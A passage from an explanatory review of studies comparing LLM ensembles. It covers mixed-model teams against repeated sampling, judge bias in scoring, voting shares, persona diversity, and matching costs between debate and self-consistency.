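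Their experiment used 42 tasks, such as debugging code, writing fiction and analyzing policy. Each team produced three responses, and judges compared the final result with one response from Claude Opus. A score of 0.5 means the two were equally good. The original judges had also picked the responses in some conditions, so Maryanskyy and colleagues repeated the scoring with two independent judges.

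| Team | How the result was produced | Original judges | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judges picked | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Opus three times | Judges picked | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Members voted for the best response | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Aggregator blended | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Haiku | Judges picked | 0.93 | 0.73 |

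The mixed teams won clearly when judges picked the winner, but by much less under independent scoring. The researchers built single-model teams only from Opus responses. If the judges preferred responses from Gemini or GPT-5.4, a mixed team would win even if variety didn't help. Teams of three Gemini or three GPT-5.4 responses would have tested this.

The theory also fits the earlier papers poorly. In this experiment, blended responses were much worse than a single response from Opus. But in the 2025 experiment on AlpacaEval, blending six WizardLM responses raised the score from 53.1% to 65.7%, and Wang and colleagues found that blending did far better than having the aggregator pick one response. Maryanskyy and colleagues call their reconciliation a hypothesis, and the effect of the aggregator may well depend on the models and tasks.

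### Comparisons at equal cost

None of these studies compares mixed models with mixed prompts at equal cost, so they don't establish which works better. Several, including those by Li and colleagues and Maryanskyy and colleagues, compare mixed models with repeated samples from one model using the same number of responses, but the costs can still differ when the models differ in size, price or response length.

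For voting, the comparison most favorable to mixing models comes from Komiyama and colleagues, who optimized each model's share of the responses. With five or more votes, their mixture was more accurate than any single model given the same number of votes. In the limit of many votes, an optimized mixture cannot do worse than its best member, because all the votes can go to that model. But finding good shares takes data, and when the researchers learned them from only five AIME 2025 problems, the mixture only came close to the best single model. The ensemble of models that lost to self-consistency in 2022 used equal shares, so it could not give weak models fewer votes.

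Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* that two diverse agents can match or beat 16 identical ones. However, they compared their mixture of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with the average of the three models used separately, which does not show whether the mixture would beat the best of the three.

They also varied the personas in the prompts while using the same three models. On GSM8K and ARC, varied personas raised the vote's score in all ten comparisons, by about 3 points on average, with the same number of agents. The scores move in steps of about 0.8 points, so each test probably had around 126 questions, and each gain amounts to only a few of them. Still, the consistent gains suggest that varied prompts can improve an ensemble that already mixes models.

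Costs are harder to match when models read one another's work. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calculates how many single responses would use as many tokens as a debate. With K copies and T rounds, in which each copy reads the others' latest messages, the number is

KT + (T − 1) × K(K − 1) × r

where r is the share of a single call's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. If r is one half, a debate among five copies over two rounds costs as much as 20 single responses, although it makes only ten calls.

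A weak baseline can hide this drawback. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed nine studies of systems in which models work together and found 123 comparisons where the system beat a single greedy response. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the baseline was repeated sampling. In a new experiment on MMLU-Pro with one open model, neither debate nor Mixture-of-Agents beat self-consistency with the same number of tokens. Every member was the same model, so this experiment tests the value of communication but not of mixing models.
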